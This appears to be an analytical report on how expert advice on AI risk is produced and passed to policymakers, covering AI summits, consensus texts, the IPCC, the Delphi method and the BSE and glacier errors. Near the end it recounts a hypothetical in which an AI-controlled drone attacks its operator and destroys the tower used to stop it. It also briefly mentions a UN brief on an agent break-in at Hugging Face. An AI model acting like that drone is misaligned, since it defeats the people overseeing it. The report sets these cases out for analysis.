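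The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed a longer ministerial statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

The most useful document from the Seoul summit was a commitment by sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would refuse to develop or release a model. They promised to do this by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Journalists had not seen the companies negotiate the commitment, but anyone could check at the deadline whether a framework existed. Most of the best-known developers had published one by then, while several other signatories had not. Outsiders could therefore learn more from this commitment than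 from the Bletchley statement on testing, even though the press had seen less of the Seoul meeting.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Grand Palais, including far more researchers and representatives of civil society groups and smaller companies than at Bletchley. The organisers had consulted more than 11,000 members of the public online beforehand. Journalists could attend or watch many of the panels on the first day, and broadcasters carried the leaders' speeches on the second. President Emmanuel Macron's dinner for leaders and executives was closed, as were the negotiations on the final statement.

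A draft of that statement leaked before the summit. Some AI safety researchers immediately criticised it for hardly mentioning severe risks, and a few urged governments not to sign. The leak, unlike the official press arrangements, gave critics time to react to the wording, but it does not appear to have changed the result much. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

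The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Reporters could hear part of this disagreement directly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who attended, afterwards called the summit a missed opportunity. Unions had used the same phrase about the Bletchley summit, for nearly the opposite reason.

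### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 and lasted most of a week. It combined a diplomatic meeting with a trade exhibition and hundreds of public sessions, many of which the organisers streamed. Anyone could register, and the Indian government counted more than 500,000 visitors, including people who came only for the exhibition. Students, start-ups and civil society groups could attend in numbers that would have been impossible at Bletchley Park.

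They did not get the same access to decision-makers. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met company heads at a separate roundtable, and officials negotiated the declaration in private. On the first day, security staff cleared exhibitors from the halls before Modi's visit. One of the most widely shared images of the week showed Modi and a line of executives with joined hands raised, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who stood side by side, did not hold hands. The image gave the public some insight into relations between the two companies, but not into what they had told the Indian government.

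The New Delhi declaration came out on 21 February, and 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it. This time they included the United States and Britain, along with China. The text emphasised wider access to AI and its use for economic development, and relied on voluntary cooperation. Several leading developers agreed to publish data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Ministers announced investment pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure.

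### Public speeches beside closed sessions

At all four summits, reporters saw prepared speeches, while the negotiations and the most sensitive talks with companies took place elsewhere. At Asilomar, 16 reporters heard the working discussion in the conference chapel but had to wait to publish. Ministers and executives are least likely to say anything unplanned in a speech, so hundreds of journalists listening to one may learn less about where experts disagree than the reporters at Asilomar did.

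The hosts have reasons for this arrangement. A minister who suggests a compromise in front of reporters may look weak at home, and a company cannot describe a vulnerability to an audience that includes its rivals and the press. At Asilomar, most speakers were academics who expected to publish their results anyway, and there were few enough reporters for the organisers to know each one and rely on the embargo. At a summit with hundreds of accredited journalists, somebody would probably break an embargo.

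A host could still try a version of the 1975 terms by letting a small group of reporters sit in on one roundtable, with an embargo until the end of the day and a rule against naming speakers. The reporters could then say whether the chair's summary left out a major disagreement, which nobody could do independently at Bletchley. A host that picked only sympathetic or very large outlets would get less scrutiny. None of the four summits opened its confidential working sessions to the press in this way, so there is no evidence from AI summits on how much it would reduce candor.

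### Why the subject moved from risk to investment

As the summits grew, safety went from being in the title at Bletchley to being one theme among several in Paris. By then, heads of government were competing to announce data centres, and Macron promised €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI on the eve of the Paris summit.

| Summit | Participants | Main text endorsed by | US | China |
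|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 100 guests planned | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders by video, ministers in person | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 60 countries and bodies | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 500,000 visitors, with exhibition | 88 countries and bodies | Yes | Yes |

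One explanation, probably partly true, is that larger meetings bring in more interests, so severe risks from a few frontier models have to compete for attention with jobs, languages, energy and trade. Countries that do not build frontier models have good reason to care more about getting access to them, and many of these countries were not at Bletchley.

The summits' agenda began to move away from catastrophic risk when leaders in Seoul placed innovation and inclusion beside safety, though Seoul was a smaller event than Bletchley. The groups that Britain left out in 2023 wanted governments to regulate employers, lenders and police forces that used AI. If wider attendance had driven the agenda, the harms from those uses should have replaced catastrophic risk as the main subject, but investment largely replaced it instead.

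The politics of governments explain more. France wanted to attract data centres and support its own developer, Mistral, and had chosen the themes of its summit long before it began. India wanted foreign capital and AI for development. The United States endorsed the Bletchley text under President Joe Biden and rejected the Paris one three weeks after Donald Trump took office. Britain had hosted the first summit, but it also refused to sign in Paris and within days renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

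Four summits are too few to separate these causes, especially because each host chose both the guests and the agenda. A government that wants investment invites investors, so a host's politics may take effect partly through a wider guest list. A large, open summit whose host cared mainly about catastrophic risk would be a better test, but none has been held.

### The King's meeting of 17 September 2026

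In September 2026 King Charles brought AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. The public could see much of the event. *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026) quoted excerpts of the opening speech that the palace had released in advance, and Associated Press' *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026) drew on a transcript of the King's opening remarks. A pool photographer, working on behalf of all the news outlets, photographed the King walking to the meeting with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, also attended. Associated Press could report only that the palace expected a representative from Anthropic.

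An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that the company and OpenAI were gambling with human life. Amodei had written that the industry might need to slow down, and Altman had agreed that slowing down could be worthwhile despite the drawbacks. In his opening remarks, the King told the guests that people were "anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny". A photograph and a transcript of those remarks do not show whether Huang or Hassabis offered any reassurance, or whether the companies disagreed about slowing down.

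The palace said the talks aimed to "advance thinking" on principles that industry, experts and society could support. The King does not make AI policy, so a private conversation at Dumfries House needs less public scrutiny than the White House meeting of 4 August, where officials showed companies a government framework. But Narayan was also present, and a minister can take what executives say back to a department that does make policy. Outsiders would need the full guest list and at least an unattributed summary of the replies to judge the meeting's influence.

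## How a consensus statement is made and what it leaves out

Everyone who endorses a consensus statement has to find it acceptable, so its authors tend to soften or drop any claim that one of them rejects. How much the statement loses this way depends on who can remove a claim. Outsiders can judge what was lost only if they can see earlier drafts or the individual opinions behind the final wording.

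### Who can remove a claim

Organisers rule out some claims before anyone starts writing, when they choose the authors and decide what the text will cover. The UN General Assembly, for example, barred its scientific panel on AI from discussing military uses. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that it leaves out autonomous weapons for this reason. Outsiders can easily notice a written restriction, but they are less likely to notice that nobody invited the scientists who would have raised a particular objection, even if the organisers publish the list of participants.

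Whoever writes the first draft can also omit a claim without defending the omission. Outsiders seldom see this happen, because first drafts are usually private. The EU's code of practice was an exception, with three published drafts.

Reviewers can ask for a deletion, but the drafters normally decide whether to make it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after each report, so readers can often find out why the authors removed a sentence from a chapter by searching these records. Few AI processes publish such records.

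When participants cannot agree on wording, the person most willing to hold out has the most power. The group can delete the sentence, attribute it to "some experts", add a footnote or choose a vaguer word. A vaguer word lets everyone agree, but readers cannot tell that there was a dispute. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States reportedly insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a newspaper reported this demand, and the United States refused to sign anyway.

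The approval rule determines how many objectors it takes to remove a claim. If every participant must agree, one is enough. If a chair decides, objectors have to persuade the chair. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 needed support from 90 per cent of participants. In a group of ten, that rule would let nine participants overrule one objector, but any two objectors could block a claim.

People who are asked only to sign a finished text cannot remove anything from it. They can refuse to sign, but readers cannot tell from the list of signatories who refused and who was never asked.

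### Ten experts and one sentence

Suppose ten experts privately estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent. A minister wants their advice on an expensive safeguard and has decided it is worth the money if the chance is above 2 per cent.

If the experts insist on a figure they all accept, the most they can say is that the chance is "at least 0.5 per cent". Nine of the ten think it is higher, and one of those nine thinks it is a hundred times higher. The minister still does not know whether it exceeds 2 per cent. The figure also depends entirely on the most sceptical expert. If that expert had answered 0.1 per cent, the joint figure would have been 0.1 per cent.

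The median is 5 per cent, which would lead the minister to buy the safeguard. No single expert can move the median very far, but the median does not show that four experts put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The mean is 12.45 per cent, and one expert's answer of 50 per cent accounts for two-fifths of it. Without that expert, the mean would fall to about 8.3 per cent, while the median would stay at 5.

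A published range of 0.5 to 50 per cent would show the minister how widely the experts disagree, which neither average does. But it would not show whether most of the answers were near the bottom or the top, and the minister might quote whichever end was convenient. A list of all ten answers without names would be more useful and fit on one line. It would show six experts above the minister's threshold, three below it and one exactly on it.

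Even with the full list of estimates, the minister would not know who is right. The expert who said 0.5 per cent may know something the others do not. The estimates are also comparable only if the experts all answered the same question, with the same date and the same definition of a catastrophe.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked many of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent and the mean was between 14 and 20 per cent.

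### How governments approve climate summaries

The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, is the best-studied producer of consensus texts. Lindsey Fielder Cook, who attended its 2022 mitigation session for a Quaker organisation, explains that about every seven years hundreds of scientists, nearly all unpaid, write a report of more than 1,000 pages. Governments help to settle the outline and nominate authors, and under the procedures of the IPCC (2018) they join the experts for the second round of review.

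Governments accept the long chapters without discussing them line by line. According to the IPCC (2024), later changes to the chapters, apart from minor editing, may only bring them into line with the Summary for Policymakers, and the IPCC must list these changes in writing. But governments approve every sentence of this short summary by consensus, in a session with the scientists who wrote it (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*). The book chapter *Politics of Approval* calls this session the governments' last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" what the scientists have written. Governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session starts.

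The public and nearly all of the press cannot watch governments edit an IPCC summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that only one media outlet, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, could observe the week in March 2023 when delegates from 195 countries edited the summary of the sixth assessment. The Bulletin's account was enough for outsiders to learn which governments had objected to what, and EcoWatch concluded from it that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the message.

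Fielder Cook notes that in these sessions the IPCC may refuse changes that compromise the integrity of the science. The rules prevent errors much better than omissions, because scientists can stop a government from inserting a false sentence, but any government can hold up a true one until the others agree to weaken or drop it.

### The cuts of 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter soon afterwards that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, including nearly all the examples. Sometimes one or two countries had been enough to get a sentence deleted.

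Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments were preparing to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement, and a chart showing rapid growth in emissions from the better-off developing countries could have been used against those countries in the talks. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, who had helped write the report, criticised the deletion in *Science*. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had also helped write it, replied that the choice of how to present such data has political implications. The emissions data were accurate, but sorting countries by current income instead of, say, past emissions affects which ones appear responsible.

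The material stayed in the chapter and the longer Technical Summary, so outsiders could find out what was missing from the approved summary, but a minister who read only the approved summary would not have known to look for it.

Government approval also has benefits. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that it gives governments a sense of ownership of the text and is expected to make the reports more legitimate and relevant. A government that has agreed to every sentence will also find it awkward to dismiss the science later.

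Governments also argue to keep wording in. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, describes long arguments between developing and developed countries over the term "losses and damages" in the summary on climate impacts that governments approved in February 2022. The term affects who should pay for climate harm, and it remained in one of the summary's headline findings.

### Whether scientists understate risks

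Scientists may be overcautious even without pressure from governments. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic prediction that fails can damage a reputation more than a cautious one that proves too low. Critics who accuse climate researchers of alarmism add to the pressure to be cautious.

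Sea level projections are a good example of what a consensus statement can leave out. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because its authors did not think they understood it well enough. The summary mentioned the omission, but 59 centimetres is easier to remember than the caveat. In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for faster ice flow and projected 26 to 82 centimetres for roughly the same period.

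The record on temperature is different. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted faster warming than has occurred since, partly because emissions of some greenhouse gases grew more slowly than it had assumed. Climate scientists therefore do not understate everything. The risk of understatement seems greatest when they leave out a process because they cannot yet quantify it.

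Much of frontier AI risk is hard to quantify, so the same thing could easily happen there. The 2009 AAAI panel, which saw little urgency in long-term AI risks, is consistent with this. But some people in AI have reasons to exaggerate. A researcher may attract funding with an alarming forecast, and a company may benefit if people believe its models are dangerously powerful. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that developers hype their models by presenting their own failures of testing and oversight as startling behaviour by machines. Readers of an AI consensus text therefore cannot assume that the true risk is higher than the text suggests.

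### Four AI texts

Experts have used very different procedures to produce joint texts on AI risk.

| Text | Who drafts | Who approves | How dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Each signatory individually | People decline to sign |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Planning committee | Committee, after comments from participants | Text keeps to points of broad agreement |
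| International AI Safety Report, 2024–26 | Writers whom the chair appoints | Chair, under the rules for the first report | Differing views in the text; for the first report, also footnotes or an appendix |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Panel of 40 members | Members, by "broad consensus" | General disclaimer, and unnamed "some" and "others" |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they could not attach reservations.

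The one-sentence statement contains no probability, date or policy, which helps to explain why so many rivals could agree on it. All ten experts in the invented example could sign it too, because even a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction would be frightening. The statement was useful in 2023 because many politicians did not know that the people building these systems took the possibility seriously. It was much less useful to an official who had to choose between a licensing scheme and more research.

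More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included academics from China and the United States and staff of several leading developers. A planning committee had prepared a draft, which it revised over several rounds of comments and published in May as the Singapore Consensus. The document covers research on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

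People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a research agenda. An expert who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent may both want better tests. The committee kept to points of broad consensus, so readers cannot tell which proposals were left out for lack of support, or how much support a proposal needed.

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel cannot veto a sentence, as governments can at the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that the panel provided only technical feedback.

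Rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final version could ask for their views to appear in a footnote or an appendix. This is much better for dissenters than the IPCC's arrangement, where an objection may change the summary but readers do not see who made it. However, only panel members, who are nominated by governments and international bodies, had this right, and writers who disagreed with the chair did not.

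Those rules applied only to the first report. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that the more than 100 contributing experts collectively had full discretion over the latest edition. This may just be a different description of the same arrangement, but the difference matters to an outsider who wants to know who had the final say on a disputed sentence.

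The report also describes disagreement in its main text. The January 2025 edition explained that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is far more informative than a statement limited to what all the experts agree on, although a minister would still want to know how many experts held each view. The report does not recommend policies, so a minister cannot learn from it what the experts would do about the risk.

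Governments have even less control over the 40 experts on the UN scientific panel, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's co-chairs briefed governments on 19 June 2026, and a UN transcript shows that the organisers also wanted the panel to hear governments' opinions. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July and stated that it had full discretion over the contents.

Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. The co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore both write and apply the rules, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all member governments sets the procedures. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also notes that four of the panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies. This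 is a good reason to want a record of who objected to what, though it does not show that those members removed anything.

The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel seems to have adapted this disclaimer from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*, which used nearly the same wording but claimed "a majority consensus". Both texts describe the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the drafters presumably meant "unanimous". Readers cannot tell from the newer disclaimer whether 39 members or 25 supported a finding.

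Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and release records of its deliberations. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the objection does not come from someone opposed to having one. The preliminary report does list questions on which the evidence is weak, such as how AI affects jobs and how much it helps people develop biological weapons. But that list does not show where members disagreed, because all 40 might agree that nobody knows the answer.

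An earlier proposal would have made dissent easier to see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended an advisory council whose members could add dissenting footnotes. Each amendment to the report's wording would have needed a two-thirds majority of the council, so a single member could have recorded an objection to a sentence but not deleted it.

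In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, it notes that some experts find outcomes such as extinction plausible while "others dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. They think this apparently neutral wording still serves to justify concern about contested scenarios, and that companies' legal liability for the harm they cause would be reason enough to act.

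The panel may be right that no estimate is reliable, but it could still have asked its 40 members for their own and published the spread, with a warning about how little evidence lay behind it. Readers would then have known whether "some" meant three members or thirty. The panel promised to keep earlier versions of the brief available when it posts updates, so outsiders will be able to see any claim removed after publication, but not what the members removed before then.

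### Asking experts before they talk

Organizers of a consensus process can reduce the pressure to agree by asking for estimates before the discussion starts. The best-known way is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. A coordinator asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, then sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. The experts can revise their estimates after reading the others' reasons, and the coordinator repeats the process for one or more rounds. Junior experts do not know which answer came from the most famous person in the group, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

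In an early experiment, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, the same hundredfold spread as in the invented example. After five rounds they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody learned which figure was right, so the experiment showed only that their estimates converged.

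Other researchers have tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed these tests and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of people's first estimates in 12 of 16 studies. But many participants were students answering general knowledge questions, which is very different from experts judging an unprecedented risk. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) later compared Delphi with face-to-face meetings and two other methods, using 227 participants, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy.

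Anonymity does not completely remove the pressure to conform, because people may move towards the group's average without knowing whose answers it contains. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see the others' estimates. Those students' answers became more alike, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. A Delphi coordinator should therefore publish both the first and last rounds of estimates, so that readers can see how far the experts moved.

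An expert panel on AI could collect estimates in this way before anyone circulates a draft. The main practical difficulty is that some experts have already announced their figures. If only one member of a small panel has publicly put the risk at 50 per cent, readers will recognise that member's answer even without a name. The panel could group the answers into bands, though this would lose some detail.

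In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked 169 people to estimate global risks. About half were experts on various global risks, and the rest were forecasters with a strong record of predicting world events. They gave their own estimates first and then argued in teams for several months, with rewards for persuasive arguments. One question concerned the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12 per cent among the AI experts and about 2 per cent among the forecasters. The discussions did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

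## What reaches policymakers and how errors are caught

Even if a panel publishes all its members' estimates, the minister who has to decide will probably not read them. Ministers usually get expert advice in a short briefing from an official, who may have missed the meeting and worked from someone else's summary. Each person who passes the advice on can drop or change part of it.

### From an expert's mind to a minister's desk

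In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the company's new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. At a closed workshop, the researcher says this is "unlikely, though our tests were short". The note-taker writes that one participant thought it unlikely. The organiser's summary says that participants thought it unlikely, although two of them disagreed. An official then tells the minister that independent experts consider the danger unlikely, and the minister tells parliament that experts see no danger.

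Nobody in the example meant to deceive. The official called the experts independent because the summary did not say who they worked for.

In the table, a private record means a recording or full notes that only the organisers can consult. A published record means a full transcript with names and employers.

| Step | Typical loss | Does a private record reveal it? | Does a published record reveal it? |
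|---|---|---|---|
| Believed, then said | The probability | No | No |
| Said, then noted | The caveat | Yes, to the organisers | Yes |
| Noted, then summarised | The dissent | Yes, to the organisers | Yes |
| Summarised, then briefed | The source's interest | Only if the official asks the organisers who spoke | Yes, if outsiders also see the briefing |
| Briefed, then repeated | The remaining doubt | Only if someone with access objects | Yes, and a published summary may be enough |

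A transcript will not include a probability that an expert never mentioned, so an organiser would have to ask for it separately, for instance in an anonymous poll before the discussion. More information is lost after the meeting, in documents that governments seldom publish. The chairs' summaries at Bletchley did not attribute remarks, so officials who relied on them could not tell a company's view from a professor's.

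In each case below, someone eventually noticed the error, so these cases cannot show how many errors go unnoticed. Unnoticed errors may well be more common when the record is private.

### How the warning about mad cow disease disappeared

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. Cattle caught the disease, which destroys the brain, from feed containing the remains of infected animals. In 1988 the government asked four scientists, chaired by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on the disease and any danger to people.

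In its February 1989 report, the Southwood working party judged the risk to people remote and thought cattle would probably not pass the disease on. But it added that if this assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

A minister needed both parts of that advice. If "remote" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disease that would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, enough to justify some expensive precautions. A minister who heard only that the risk was remote might reasonably have done nothing.

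In October 2000, a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, published 16 volumes on the government's handling of BSE. The inquiry had the government's files and could question the people involved, so it could follow the advice through nearly every step. It found that officials and ministers cited the Southwood report for years as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when the report had given only a provisional opinion, and that they lost sight of its warning.

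Some of the loss had happened earlier. The working party relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without apparent harm, and the scientists expected BSE to behave the same way. Phillips criticised them for not making clear how much their conclusion depended on this assumption. Had they done so, readers would have known which new evidence to watch for.

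Such evidence arrived in May 1990, when vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so BSE might infect species that scrapie could not. The government kept reassuring the public. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

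The scientists may also have held back some of what they believed. They advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs but did not recommend banning them from everyone else's food. In a 2001 history of the case for the European Environment Agency, Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone quote Southwood as later explaining that the group had considered a wider ban "a no-goer" with the agriculture ministry. A transcript would have shown this reasoning only if the scientists had discussed it aloud.

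In November 1989 the government went further than the working party and banned the riskiest cattle organs from all human food. But officials played down the ban's importance for public health to avoid causing alarm. Phillips thought this made slaughterhouses and inspectors less careful about applying the ban, and in 1995 vets were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that had passed inspection.

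On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. This new form has killed 178 people in Britain. Many of them had probably eaten infected tissue before the 1989 ban, so more faithful use of the Southwood report could not have saved them all.

Phillips concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. The Southwood report, which was public throughout, contained the full warning, and a few scientists, such as the microbiologist Richard Lacey, publicly disputed the reassurances. Publication made it possible to detect the error, but it took seven years and human deaths for the government to correct it.

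### What the inquiry recommended

Phillips recommended that advisory committees publish their reasoning as well as their advice, and say where they were uncertain. Phillips also recommended that government departments keep enough expert staff to understand the advice and question it. Publishing the reasoning would have exposed the reliance on scrapie in 1989. A committee can publish its reasoning without admitting journalists or saying who argued for what.

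The environment minister Michael Meacher told Parliament that nearly a quarter of the issues in the Phillips report concerned scientific advisory committees (Hansard, 2000). In July, three months before the inquiry reported, the government had already published stronger guidelines on scientific advice and proposed a code for advisory committees, a minister told the House of Lords in November (Hansard, 2000). So the inquiry probably deserves only part of the credit for the greater openness that followed.

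Experts on frontier AI often give advice like Southwood's, that a disaster is unlikely but would be very serious. They could make this advice harder to quote selectively by putting the probability, the consequence and the main assumption in a single sentence, though a determined press office could still quote only part of it.

### The wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC publishes much more of its working than the Southwood group did, but a false date still went uncorrected in its 2007 assessment for almost three years. A chapter on Asia gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, traces the passage to a non-peer-reviewed 2005 report by the environmental group WWF.

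Readers could have caught some of the mistakes without knowing anything about glaciers. The same paragraph predicted both that the glaciers would vanish by 2035 and that 100,000 square kilometres of them would be left that year. A table gave one glacier's retreat as 135.2 metres a year, but the 2,840 metres it listed for 1845 to 1965 works out to less than 24 metres a year. The Canadian geographer Graham Cogley told Lincoln Daily News (2010) that the Himalayas had only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers, while the IPCC had given their current area as 500,000.

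Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) explained in a letter to *Science* where the larger figure probably came from. An earlier publication had predicted that the world's glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Someone had apparently miscopied the year as 2035 and applied the forecast to the Himalayas alone. For the Himalayan glaciers to disappear by 2035, they would have had to melt 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had over the previous four decades.

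The chapter had passed expert and government review. The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, later investigated and blamed the error mainly on how the authors had handled reviewers' comments. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate*, reviewers had doubted the forecast, including the Japanese government, which had asked how certain it was. The Hindu adds that the investigation also exposed weaknesses in how government checked the drafts it received. The comments and replies were published, so anyone could later see that the authors had had a chance to fix the passage.

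An informal warning is much harder to trace than a formal review comment. RealClimate (2010), a website run by climate scientists, credits the Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser, who helped write a different volume of the assessment, with discovering the error. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a blog post relaying a Daily Mail report, says that Kaser wrote to one of the chapter's lead authors a few months before publication and asked for the claim to be removed. The lead author denied receiving the letter. If Kaser had submitted a formal comment, both the warning and the reply would be on record.

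The false date appeared in a 938-page volume and partly in that volume's technical summary, but not in the short summary that governments approve line by line. Politicians and the public still heard it because, as Cogley and colleagues noted, people, including the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, often repeated it in good faith. When India's environment ministry published a paper in November 2009 that questioned claims of rapid glacier loss, Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were poorly substantiated and that the authors had not applied its standards of evidence properly.

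The InterAcademy Council examined the IPCC's procedures, not its scientific conclusions, according to PBS's *Review Puts UN Climate Panel on the Hot Seat*. Scientific American reports that the council wanted clearer and more strictly enforced rules for checking reports that have not been peer reviewed and marking them in the text. It did not recommend banning such reports, because they often contain relevant data. The IPCC (2026) credits the investigation with changes to how it prepares reports, expresses uncertainty and handles errors. The open review record had not prevented the mistake, but it helped investigators identify which part of the process to repair.

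### The drone that never attacked its operator

The glacier error went unnoticed in a long report, but a colonel's remark at a London conference was reported worldwide within days. The Royal Aeronautical Society held the conference, on the future of air combat, on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society's own account, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), reports just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates, including journalists.

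One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes his story from the society's account. In the story, an AI-controlled drone in a simulation had been trained with rewards for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but a human operator could refuse permission. The drone therefore attacked the operator. Hamilton said "we trained the system" not to do this by taking points away, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

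After the story spread on social media, the society added a correction on 2 June. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force had never run it, though Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson said the remarks had been taken out of context. That explanation is unconvincing, since the quoted remarks describe training a system and Hamilton admitted the mistake. The society seems to have reported the speech accurately.

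The correction greatly changes what an official should conclude. A simulation would have been evidence that a trained system had behaved this way, while a thought experiment shows only that someone can imagine it. The scenario may be realistic, but an official who wants to know how likely it is needs test results.

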